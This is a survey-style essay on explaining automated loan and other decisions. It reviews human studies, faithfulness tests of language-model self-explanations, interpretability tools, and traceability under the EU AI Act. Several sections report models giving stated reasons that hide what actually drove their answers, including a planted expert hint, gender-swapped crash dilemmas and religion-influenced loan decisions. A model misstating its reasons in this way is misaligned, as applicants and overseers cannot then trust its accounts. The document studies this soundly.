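VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, asked 252 people to play loan applicants whom a model had rejected. Some saw a single set of figures that would have led to approval, while others saw a range for each figure. For the lender in our example, the single set might be "an income of 40 and a debt of 9", and the ranges "an income of at least 40 and a debt under 10". An applicant who expects to earn 42 and owe 7 can tell from the ranges that she would get the loan. With only the single set, she has to assume that earning more and owing less wouldn't hurt her chances.

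People who saw ranges did better on twelve questions about the model, felt they understood it better and were more confident in their answers. The format (numbers, sentences or pictures) made no significant difference to their understanding. Part of the advantage of ranges is surely built into the test, since a range contains answers that someone with a single point has to guess. That is also a good reason to give applicants ranges. VanNostrand and colleagues also describe a loan experiment by Bove and others in which several counterfactuals worked better than one. Learning how the outcome varies seems to help people more than getting the same fact in different words.

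### When a language model explains itself

Language models can explain their own answers, and these explanations are easy to read even when they misdescribe how the model reached the answer. Hong and Roth (January 2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested such explanations on 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, both with and without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

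With explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Each condition had 700 predictions, so this is a difference of about 15 correct predictions, which chance alone could easily produce. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations consistently improved accuracy, which seems too strong for the human results.

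The type of alteration affected accuracy more than the explanation did. When the altered question added relevant facts, accuracy was 76 percent without an explanation and 82 percent with one. When it contradicted an assumption of the original question, accuracy was worse than chance, at 36 percent without an explanation and 40 percent with one. The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. But explanations could also mislead, as when one mentioned that some jobs are more dangerous than a mail carrier's and a volunteer wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

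Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models acting as judges. The explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, so some of this gain may have come from their answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, a judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60 percent of the time, not much more than coin flips would achieve, so such judges may be a poor substitute for human participants. The human results may be out of date, since GPT-4 is several generations old.

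### Feeling that one understands

The evidence on whether people can tell if they understand an algorithm is mixed, partly because researchers have compared different things.

Some studies compare how much people like explanations with how much they learn from them. In the experiments on drinking and driving, people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations but did not predict the app's output significantly better with them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7, and the study found no evidence that they predicted the model's output better after explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. An institution that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore send letters that people like but learn little from.

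Other studies test whether people know which of their own answers are right. In VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, participants who felt they understood the model tended to score higher, as did those who were more confident. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a model that identifies birds, found that people were more confident in their correct answers (2.95 on a four-point scale) than in their incorrect ones (2.32).

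These findings are compatible with Hong and Roth's because people may be surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones and still become much too sure of all of them after reading a fluent explanation. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a contrasting result from a study of college admissions by Cheng and others, in which explanations improved people's predictions without making them feel that they understood more.

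The rejected applicant's confidence affects what she does next. She may ask the lender before changing jobs if she is unsure whether an income of 40 is enough, but she may not ask if a well-written letter has convinced her that it is.

### From crowd workers to applicants

Vaassen's definition depends on what a person is in a position to grasp. If people predict an algorithm better after reading an explanation, at least some of them were in a position to learn something about how it behaves. They may not have been in a position to learn what causes that behavior if the test cases never separate causes from correlates.

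Failures are harder to interpret, because participants may put less effort into understanding an explanation than someone affected by a real decision would. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work, and Celar and Byrne paid £1.50 for about fifteen minutes. Someone refused a mortgage might spend an evening on the letter explaining why and phone the bank the next day. They could also keep the letter, but many of the experiments took the explanations away before the test, and some students in *Evaluating Explainable AI* found it hard to remember what they had learned.

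In other ways, the participants had advantages over real applicants. Celar and Byrne recruited only native English speakers and excluded anyone who failed their attention or memory checks. Lenders can't select their applicants like this, and some people who have just been refused a loan will be too upset to read carefully. So we can't assume real applicants would do better than the participants just because they have more at stake.

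The tasks also differ from an applicant's situation. Most participants predicted decisions about a series of strangers, while an applicant mainly wants to know about her own file. Those who estimated apartment prices were more like a clerk using a model than a person whose case is decided with one. The participants in VanNostrand and colleagues' study were closest to the applicant's position, but none had actually been refused a loan.

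A better experiment would randomly assign real rejected applicants different letters to keep. Researchers could then ask each applicant what the lender would decide if she changed her income, her debt or both, and check her answers by rerunning her file with those changes. They could also count how many people in each group later got a loan, although that would depend on money and luck as well as understanding. Even this experiment would measure what applicants understood rather than what they could have understood, since some wouldn't read even a clear letter.

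## Experiments on language models that explain their own decisions

A lender could have a language model decide on loan applications and also write the letters that explain its decisions. Researchers can test such a letter by altering the application, running the model again, and checking whether the decision changes in the way the letter implied. They don't need to recruit anyone who has been refused a loan.

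These experiments mostly test whether an explanation is faithful to what drove the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals). An explanation can be plausible and useful without being faithful. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because of her job title, but its letter gives her low income as the reason. She finds a better-paid job, which comes with a new title, and gets the loan. The letter was clear and helped her, but it gave the wrong reason for the rejection.

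### Planting a known cause

Nobody can directly observe what drove a model's answer, so researchers often introduce a known cause. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave small language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Three models picked that option about 22 percent of the time without the sentence, and adding it raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen that option. At most 1.8 percent of explanations attributed the answer to the expert in three of the four models tested, compared with 6.4 percent in the fourth.

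The explanation may omit the expert's opinion because the process that writes it never uses that opinion, or because it uses the opinion without mentioning it. The text looks the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internal states. In one model, changing the internal state along a direction that encoded the expert's choice shifted what the model was about to write. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the choice, produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect, so it remains unclear whether the explanation used the expert's opinion. The difference hardly matters to an applicant, since the letter leaves out what she needs to know in both cases.

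Planted causes also have a practical drawback. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the most capable models increasingly ignore them, which leaves researchers with nothing to check. The team wanted a test that would still work on these models.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Their measure divides the simulatability gain by the largest improvement that was possible:

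NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50 percent of the time without its explanations and 82.05 percent with them. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) divides this 9.55-point gain by the largest possible gain, 27.50 points, which gives about 35 percent. If the predictors had started at 90 percent, the same 9.55 points would have given an NSG of about 96 percent. An NSG of 100 percent means predictors with the explanations were always right, and a negative NSG means the explanations made them less accurate.

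Like the plain gain, NSG does not show which errors remain. The letter that mentioned only low income would have an NSG of 50 percent, although it wrongly led the applicant to expect a loan if she raised only her income.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, and what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The experiment used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each set.

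Except in the crash dilemmas, the second question described another real case from the same data that differed in at most two features. Invented changes can easily describe a person who couldn't exist. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to the breast cancer data, it changed a patient's age to her thirties but still described her as having reached menopause at 40 or later. Allowing two changes also tests whether an explanation conveys how features combine, which matters in cases like the rejected loan.

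Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and an NSG of 11 to 37 percent. Among the commercial models, larger ones did not consistently give more helpful explanations. The subject of the questions mattered more than model size. The average NSG was 43 percent for questions about diabetes but only 6 percent for the crash dilemmas, where one model's explanations had an NSG of −30 percent.

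Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because a model may not always answer the same question the same way. Mayne and colleagues asked one model, Qwen3-32B, each question many times. A predictor that always knew the model's most common answer could have reached an NSG of about 78 percent, but the real predictors reached only 36, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

### Whether the model knows something that others don't

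An explanation might improve predictions without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, a description of how doctors usually diagnose heart disease would help someone predict the answers of almost any competent model. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

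| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage was statistically significant but small. Another model's explanation provided between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit, so any capable model that knew the question and the answer could have supplied most of what the predictors learned.

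*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar pattern for questions about a text. The reasoning that Llama 3 wrote before answering improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

Part of the gain may also come from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict change too often. When the model's answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases, perhaps because altering a question suggests that the alteration matters. With an explanation, they did so in 12 to 20 percent of cases. A note saying that small changes usually make no difference might have produced some of the same benefit. The two strongest predictors, which made this mistake least often without explanations, gained only about 5 points from them, while the others gained 11 or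 12.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong when given it. This happened in about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. The smallest models had the highest rates, but even GPT-5.2's was nearly 8 percent. The term is slightly too strong, because the count can include cases that the predictors would have got wrong even without the explanation.

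Some of the explanations conflict with the model's other choices. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

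The stated principle sounds neutral, and someone who read only the first answer would have no reason to doubt it. But it implies that swapping the genders should make no difference, so one more run with them swapped is enough to refute it as a full account of the choice. A causal explanation identifies what made the difference to a decision, which a stated reason may not do, since a principle can justify a decision that something else caused.

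However, hidden use of gender or race was not the usual reason for misleading explanations. When models predicted people's income, their explanations were more likely to be misleading if education or occupation changed, but not if race, sex or age changed. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when a person's race and marital status changed, but its explanation had mentioned neither.

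### Finding causes by editing prompts

All of these questions had a fixed list of features and a yes-or-no answer. Most questions people ask language models are less structured, and almost anything in the prompt could cause an odd answer. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system built to find such causes automatically.

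CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly taken from real conversations, while a second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers. An investigating model then tests possible causes by editing the prompt, usually in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit, it runs the original model another 30 times and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge rates how well the experiments support the proposed cause. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

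In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a program that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Other edits showed more precisely what mattered:

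| Version of the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Original names, without the rest of the program | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what they do | 73% |

The error occurs mainly when both names suggest the limits of a range. This statement meets Vaassen's standard for a causal explanation without mentioning any mechanism inside the model.

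Language models do not reliably report what caused their decisions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 answers, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers, although the show was as famous as before.

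Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether two models' explanations of their own behaviour helped other models predict the effect of edits like these. The explanations didn't help, whereas those in Mayne and colleagues' study did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may account for the difference, which seems likely to me given the results with swapped explanations. If most of the benefit comes from sensible reasons that any capable model could give, it should disappear for behaviour that has no sensible reason, which is the kind CHIVE looks for.

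Training the models on CHIVE's findings led to explanations that helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate, because the models confidently described specific effects that were often wrong. The models did much better when they were trained to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted those effects equally well, so this experiment gave no evidence that the models had privileged knowledge of themselves.

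### Reading a model's internal states

If a model's own account is unreliable, one might hope to read the causes from its internal states instead. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an internal state in ordinary sentences.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an internal state down into features, each with a short label.

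Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether each of 1,294 edits would change Gemma's behaviour. Its score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour above one that did not, so guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.814 with only the conversation, and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it could also use one of the tools. Two other predictors did no better with the tools, and one of them did much worse with two of the tools.

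The tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described a causal link for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Its descriptions could also be misleading. In one conversation about goals on the streaming site Twitch, the user did not name a channel, but Gemma looked up one called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. However, xQc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

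The tools have helped researchers uncover strange behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues also prevented the predictor from changing anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The finding is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn what caused a decision just by inspecting a model. Someone who can run the model would do better to rerun it with an edited prompt.

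### Predictors that solve the task themselves

Most of these studies used language models as predictors because they are much cheaper than people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such predictors can score well without using the explanation.

The experiments tested models that classify texts, for example by sorting biographies by profession. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would match it 50 percent of the time. Predictors given only the task and the names of the categories matched it more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. To reach 70 percent, a predictor that matches all of the classifier's correct answers must also match 40 percent of its mistakes. The likely reason for these shared mistakes is that the same texts are difficult for both models.

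Adding explanations usually changed the predictions only a little, and the quality of the explanations seemed to matter surprisingly little. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Predictors scored 0.712 with either explanation. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

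Poché and colleagues found that hiding the names of the categories, by calling them "Class 0", "Class 1" and so on, rewards explanations for revealing what the labels mean. The names are hidden so that a predictor can't answer "surgeon" just because a biography mentions surgery, and has to work out what each label means. They invented an explanation that only associates Class 0 with the word "surgeon", and it scored higher than every genuine method of the same type, even though it contains no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

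*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a test of an explanation must be able to refute it. If a predictor would succeed even with a worthless explanation, its success is not evidence that an explanation is good. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend including many cases that the classifier got wrong, comparing every method with one that only leaks the labels, and using several different predictors.

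These problems affect the study of NSG less because it subtracts how well predictors do without the explanation. The resulting score excludes what the predictors already knew about the task, but it still includes anything the explanation teaches them about it. The comparison with other models' explanations is therefore more informative about faithfulness than the headline figure of 11 to 37 percent.

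### Race, gender and religion in hiring and lending

Small influences on a model's decisions can be important even if they hardly affect how predictable the model is on average. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for attributes that change a model's decisions but that the model does not cite in the reasoning it writes before deciding. They tested seven language models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

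Their method does not need a list of suspected biases. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests attributes that might matter, such as gender or a formal writing style. For each attribute, the system creates two versions of many applications that are meant to differ in nothing else, and compares the decisions. It reports an attribute if it satisfies two conditions:

- One version is accepted significantly more often than the other.
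- The model cites the attribute in no more than 30 percent of its responses to the pairs where the decision changed.

In one pair of loan applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

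In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations, usually without saying so. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. In lending, five models favoured women, and two Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone. Every unmentioned effect of gender favoured women, and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also finds that language models favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled candidates.

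These results are fairly convincing because the same directions appeared across three tasks and in models from several companies. However, some pairs of applications may have differed in more than the intended way. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 percent of the suggested attributes because the altered applications had changed something else too, but they may have missed others.

The method probably misses some influences as well. It compares overall acceptance rates, so opposite effects on different applicants could cancel out. It also counts an attribute as cited even when the model says the attribute was not a factor. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, mentions race far more than the other models do, but in lending it sometimes adds that race is irrelevant. If race did affect one of those decisions, that statement would be more misleading than not mentioning race, but the method would count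 it as disclosure.

### What a high prediction score shows about causes

An explanation that helps people or models predict what happens when an input changes probably contains some true information about how the output depends on that input, at least when the test changes features separately.

An explanation can leave out an important cause and still get a very high score. Suppose a lender's model accurately explains how it uses applicants' finances but never mentions religion. Researchers change only the religion on each application, which reverses 4 decisions in 100. A predictor who trusts the explanation expects no changes, and so is right 96 percent of the time but wrong about every applicant whose religion made a difference. If predictors were right 72 percent of the time without the explanation, the NSG is (96 − 72) / (100 − 72), or about 86 percent, which is more than twice the best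 result in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

A true explanation can get a low score if predictors fail to use it or if the model's answers are partly random.

Prediction scores are therefore better for comparing methods of explanation than for certifying a particular letter. A lender that wants to know whether religion affects its decisions has to test religion specifically and look at the cases where the decision changes. An applicant who suspects that her name counted against her would learn more from having her application rerun under another name than from asking the model for its reasons. She might need dozens of runs with each name, because a single different answer could be due to chance.

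## Traceability and what records of a decision can show

An applicant can have her application rerun under another name only if the lender still has the figures she submitted and the version of the model used to assess them. Such records make a decision traceable, but writers on traceability have had different kinds of records in mind, and an applicant would learn different things from each.

### Following the steps of one computation

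MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, applied several hundred hand-written rules. If a doctor asked how it had reached a conclusion, it displayed the rules it had used. In 1983, William Clancey argued that such a trace often lacked what the doctor wanted to know. For example, one rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug discolours growing teeth. The program didn't need that reason to work, so nobody had put it in the rule and no trace could include it. William Swartout made a similar complaint. To address it, his team developed a framework called Explainable Expert Systems, which Beaudouin and colleagues date to 1991. The framework recorded the reasoning behind a program's design for use in explanations.

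The tetracycline trace identifies a cause, since the rule would not have excluded an older child, but it gives no justification. Taylor's mortgage applicant also lacked a justification when she asked why her loan history mattered.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) uses "run transparency" to mean knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. She distinguishes this from knowing which algorithm a program carries out and from knowing how the code carries it out, and argues that people can have any one of these without the others. Some faults are visible only in the run. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt data from telescopes carried by balloons, which nobody would discover by reading the code. Similarly, the lender's rule could be correct but run on an income in the wrong currency.

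Creel also warns that although the path a program took can always be followed in principle, checking every step of a long program by hand might take more than a lifetime. Following one path may also reveal little about the others. If an input immediately produces an error message, an engineer can follow that run completely and learn nothing about how the program handles valid inputs.

### Documenting data, design and decisions

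Standards bodies define traceability more broadly. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that defines it as the degree to which people can establish relationships between items such as requirements, parts of a system and tests. Under this definition, a memo that connects the income threshold of 40 to a lending policy makes the lender's rule more traceable, even if the memo isn't about any particular applicant.

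In its 2019 guidelines, the EU's expert group on AI asked organisations to document their data, how they gathered and labelled it, their algorithms and the resulting decisions, partly so that people could find out why a decision was wrong. Beaudouin and colleagues note that the European Commission treats traceability as a part of transparency, alongside explainability and communication, whereas they treat transparency as contributing to traceability.

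Kroll's definition in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) is more demanding. He thinks traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Under this definition, every traceable system comes with an explanation. It is more informative to ask what the records provide by themselves. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) has a definition better suited to this question. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

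In 2021, Cobbe, Lee and Singh proposed a related standard called reviewability. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) draws on it in asking for records that are accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will review the system. The paper distinguishes between records produced by a system, such as logs of its inputs and results, and records about it, such as risk assessments and staff manuals.

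Some of a decision's history usually lies outside the organisation that made it. The lender might get the figure for an applicant's debt from a credit bureau, which got it from a card company. Singh, Cobbe and Norval therefore call for "decision provenance", which *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes as following data across technical and organisational boundaries. If the card company reported a debt that the applicant had already repaid, the decision would depend on a mistake even if the lender's own log were flawless.

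Organisations already keep many records, mostly for their own use. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who work with algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 percent said their organisation automatically records information about its system, and 74 percent said it keeps records to monitor or improve performance. But 16 percent reported problems in the records, such as missing details and inconsistencies, and 23 percent said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. The participants came from an online platform and described their own employers, so the percentages are only rough. Logs are evidence of what happened, but people can falsify them. One participant described colleagues who changed large amounts of information to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

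### Tracing a decision to training data

People may also want to trace a trained model's decision back to the data used to build the model. Good record-keeping makes part of this easy. aai-institute's *Record keeping* lists practices such as giving every data set and training run a unique identifier, so that engineers can reconstruct how a model was built.

The applicant could learn from such an identifier that the lender trained its model on a certain file of 10,000 past loans, but not which of those loans mattered to her rejection. Whether a given loan mattered is a causal question about whether the model would still have rejected her if the lender had left that loan out of the training data. An engineer would have to retrain the model 10,000 times to answer it exactly for every loan. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang showed how to estimate the answers without retraining, by calculating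 how a small change in the weight of one training example would affect the finished model.

Even exact answers might not help the rejected applicant much. Leaving any single loan out of the training data would probably make no difference, while leaving out every loan from a recession might lower the income threshold enough for her to qualify. Training examples can matter in combination even when none matters alone, just as her income and debt do.

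### The logging duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses. The Act defines AI systems as ones that infer how to generate their outputs, so it would probably cover a trained credit model but might not cover the lender's hand-written rule.

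*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, aims for "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose. Logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Legislators left the contents of the logs largely open, setting a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. These systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

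The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it begins on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the duty begins are exempt unless their designs later change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid the duty indefinitely.

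Article 12 is meant mainly for companies and regulators, and it gives applicants no right to see their logs. In Austria, a phone company turned down a customer after an automated credit check, and the customer had to go to court to find out how the check had worked.

### A log of the rejected application

A fairly thorough log of the lender's decision might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
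| Time | 3 March, 10:42 |
| Income | 30, from a payslip, typed in by clerk 14 |
| Debt | 12, from a credit bureau's file of 1 March |
| Years in job | 2, from the application form |
| Postcode | From the application form |
| Rule | Version 3, in force since 1 January |
| Steps | Income at least 40? No. Reject. |
| Output | Rejected |
| Human step | Officer 27 confirmed the rejection at 11:05 |

With this log, the applicant could check all the figures against her own papers. If one was wrong, she would know whether to complain to the lender or the credit bureau. She could also find out whether the lender had judged her by an outdated version of its rule.

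But she might conclude that an income of 40 would have been enough, because income is the only test listed under "Steps". The program stopped after that test and never checked her debt, so an accurate trace can lead her to the same mistake as a letter that mentions only her income.

The entry about the officer also doesn't show whether he spent twenty minutes on the file or clicked "confirm" without opening it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which such logs don't capture.

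Other people's logs can sometimes show whether different inputs would have changed a decision. Suppose version 3 approved someone with an income of 40, a debt of 9, 2 years in the job and the same postcode as a rejected applicant. The rejected applicant would have got the loan with those figures, provided that the log lists everything that affected the decision. But the archive contains only combinations that real people submitted, so an exact match is very unlikely if a model has hundreds of inputs.

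### Running the logged decision again

A log is much more useful if the lender also keeps a working copy of the system. An auditor can then rerun a rejected application exactly as logged. If the system now approves it, the log may be missing something, such as a hardware fault or an officer's intervention. If the system rejects it again, the auditor can change the inputs to find out what would have reversed the decision.

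For this to work, the copy has to contain everything that affected the original decision, including any outside data the system looked up. If the system makes random choices, the auditor needs the random numbers it used or enough reruns to estimate the chance of each outcome.

The applicant's purpose determines which version of the model she needs. Suppose the lender raised its income threshold from 40 to 45 in April. The old version would approve an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 9, and the new one would reject her. To contest the March decision, she needs to know how the old version behaves, whereas for recourse she needs the new one. A lender that overwrites its model every few months could still give her good advice about her next application, but might be unable to check whether it had handled the last one correctly.

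### Deriving causes from database records

Database research connects records to causes precisely. The provenance of a database answer is a record of which stored facts produced it and how they were combined. In 2010, Alexandra Meliou and colleagues showed how to derive causes from provenance, using an adaptation of Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation.

A stored fact is a cause of an answer if deleting it would remove the answer, possibly after somebody has deleted certain other facts without removing the answer. Those other facts are called a contingency set. The fewer of them it takes, the greater the fact's responsibility:

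responsibility = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency set)

Take the approved applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 5 and 6 years in the job. Suppose the database stores three facts about her: *I* (her income is at least 40), *D* (her debt is under 10) and *Y* (she has spent at least 5 years in the job). The provenance of her approval is

(*I* and *D*) or (*I* and *Y*)

Deleting *I* alone removes the approval, so *I* has a responsibility of 1. Deleting *D* removes the approval only if *Y* has also been deleted, so *D* has a contingency set of one fact and a responsibility of 1/2. The same is true of *Y*.

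A log of steps could easily miss one of these causes. If a program checked income, then debt, and approved the loan as soon as the rule allowed, it would never check her years in the job. The provenance includes them because it covers every way the stored facts support the answer under the rule, whichever path the program took.

The method also works for missing answers, where a cause is an absent fact that would produce the answer if added, possibly after others are added. The rejected applicant lacks all three facts. Adding *I* produces an approval once *D* or *Y* is present, and adding *D* or *Y* does so once *I* is present, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. She can't be approved without *I*, which is clear from the formula but not from the equal scores.

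We need the rule to derive the causes, because we couldn't write the formula from the stored facts and the decision alone. A large trained model rarely has a formula that anyone could read, so an auditor needs to be able to rerun it. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) discusses another approach from computer science, which uses structural causal models to account for automated decisions. In principle, such a model could include the clerk and the credit bureau as well as the algorithm.

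### Whether a traceable decision is an explained one

A traceable decision need not be causally transparent, despite Vaassen's footnote. An auditor who reads the rejected applicant's log without knowing the rule learns several causes of the rejection but not how the outcome varies with them.

Causal explanation does not always require records either. If the lender published its rule and kept no logs, an applicant who knew her own figures could usually work out why it had rejected her. The student who wants a government job hasn't applied yet, so there is no decision to trace, but she still needs to know what would get her the job.

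Records matter more when something has gone wrong. Suppose an applicant has an income of 45, a debt of 9 and 2 years in the job, and the lender rejects her because a clerk typed her debt as 90. She can tell from the published rule that she should have got the loan, but not whether the fault lies with the clerk, the credit bureau, an outdated version of the rule or an officer who overrode it. Explaining a past decision requires establishing what went into it, and people's memories are rarely good enough for that. Traceability is therefore close to necessary for contestation, but much less important for recourse.

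Even a complete trace may not settle a complaint. *From Traceability to Justifiability* points out that a traced record does not establish whether an action was justified. A log can show that officer 27 confirmed the rejection and which policy he was following, but people can still disagree about whether he should have made an exception.

Traceability and simulatability can also occur separately. An engineer could log every multiplication in a neural network that no person could work through in reasonable time. A shopkeeper who gives credit by a simple rule and keeps no records has a simulatable rule but untraceable decisions. Having both is more useful than having either alone. Someone with the lender's rule and the log can check by hand that the recorded figures lead to a rejection, then try other figures, without access to the lender's computer.

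### Canada's visa triage system

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The system automatically finds some applicants eligible but never refuses anyone. Officers make the final decision on every application, and the department doesn't tell them the sorting rules or the results of the system's analysis, to avoid influencing their decisions.

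In a mandatory impact assessment, the department describes the extensive records it keeps, including audit trails, logs of system changes and overrides, and documented procedures for testing for bias and fixing data problems. It repeatedly states that many of these materials are not public.

It did publish the assessment and a review by Canada's National Research Council. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, but only nine call for a long written answer. The review gives more information about the technology, including that the model is a decision tree and that the reviewers endorsed retraining it every three months. The reviewers also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. The assessment gives little detail about which features the model uses, how it measures complexity, or how the sorting affects what happens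 to an application.

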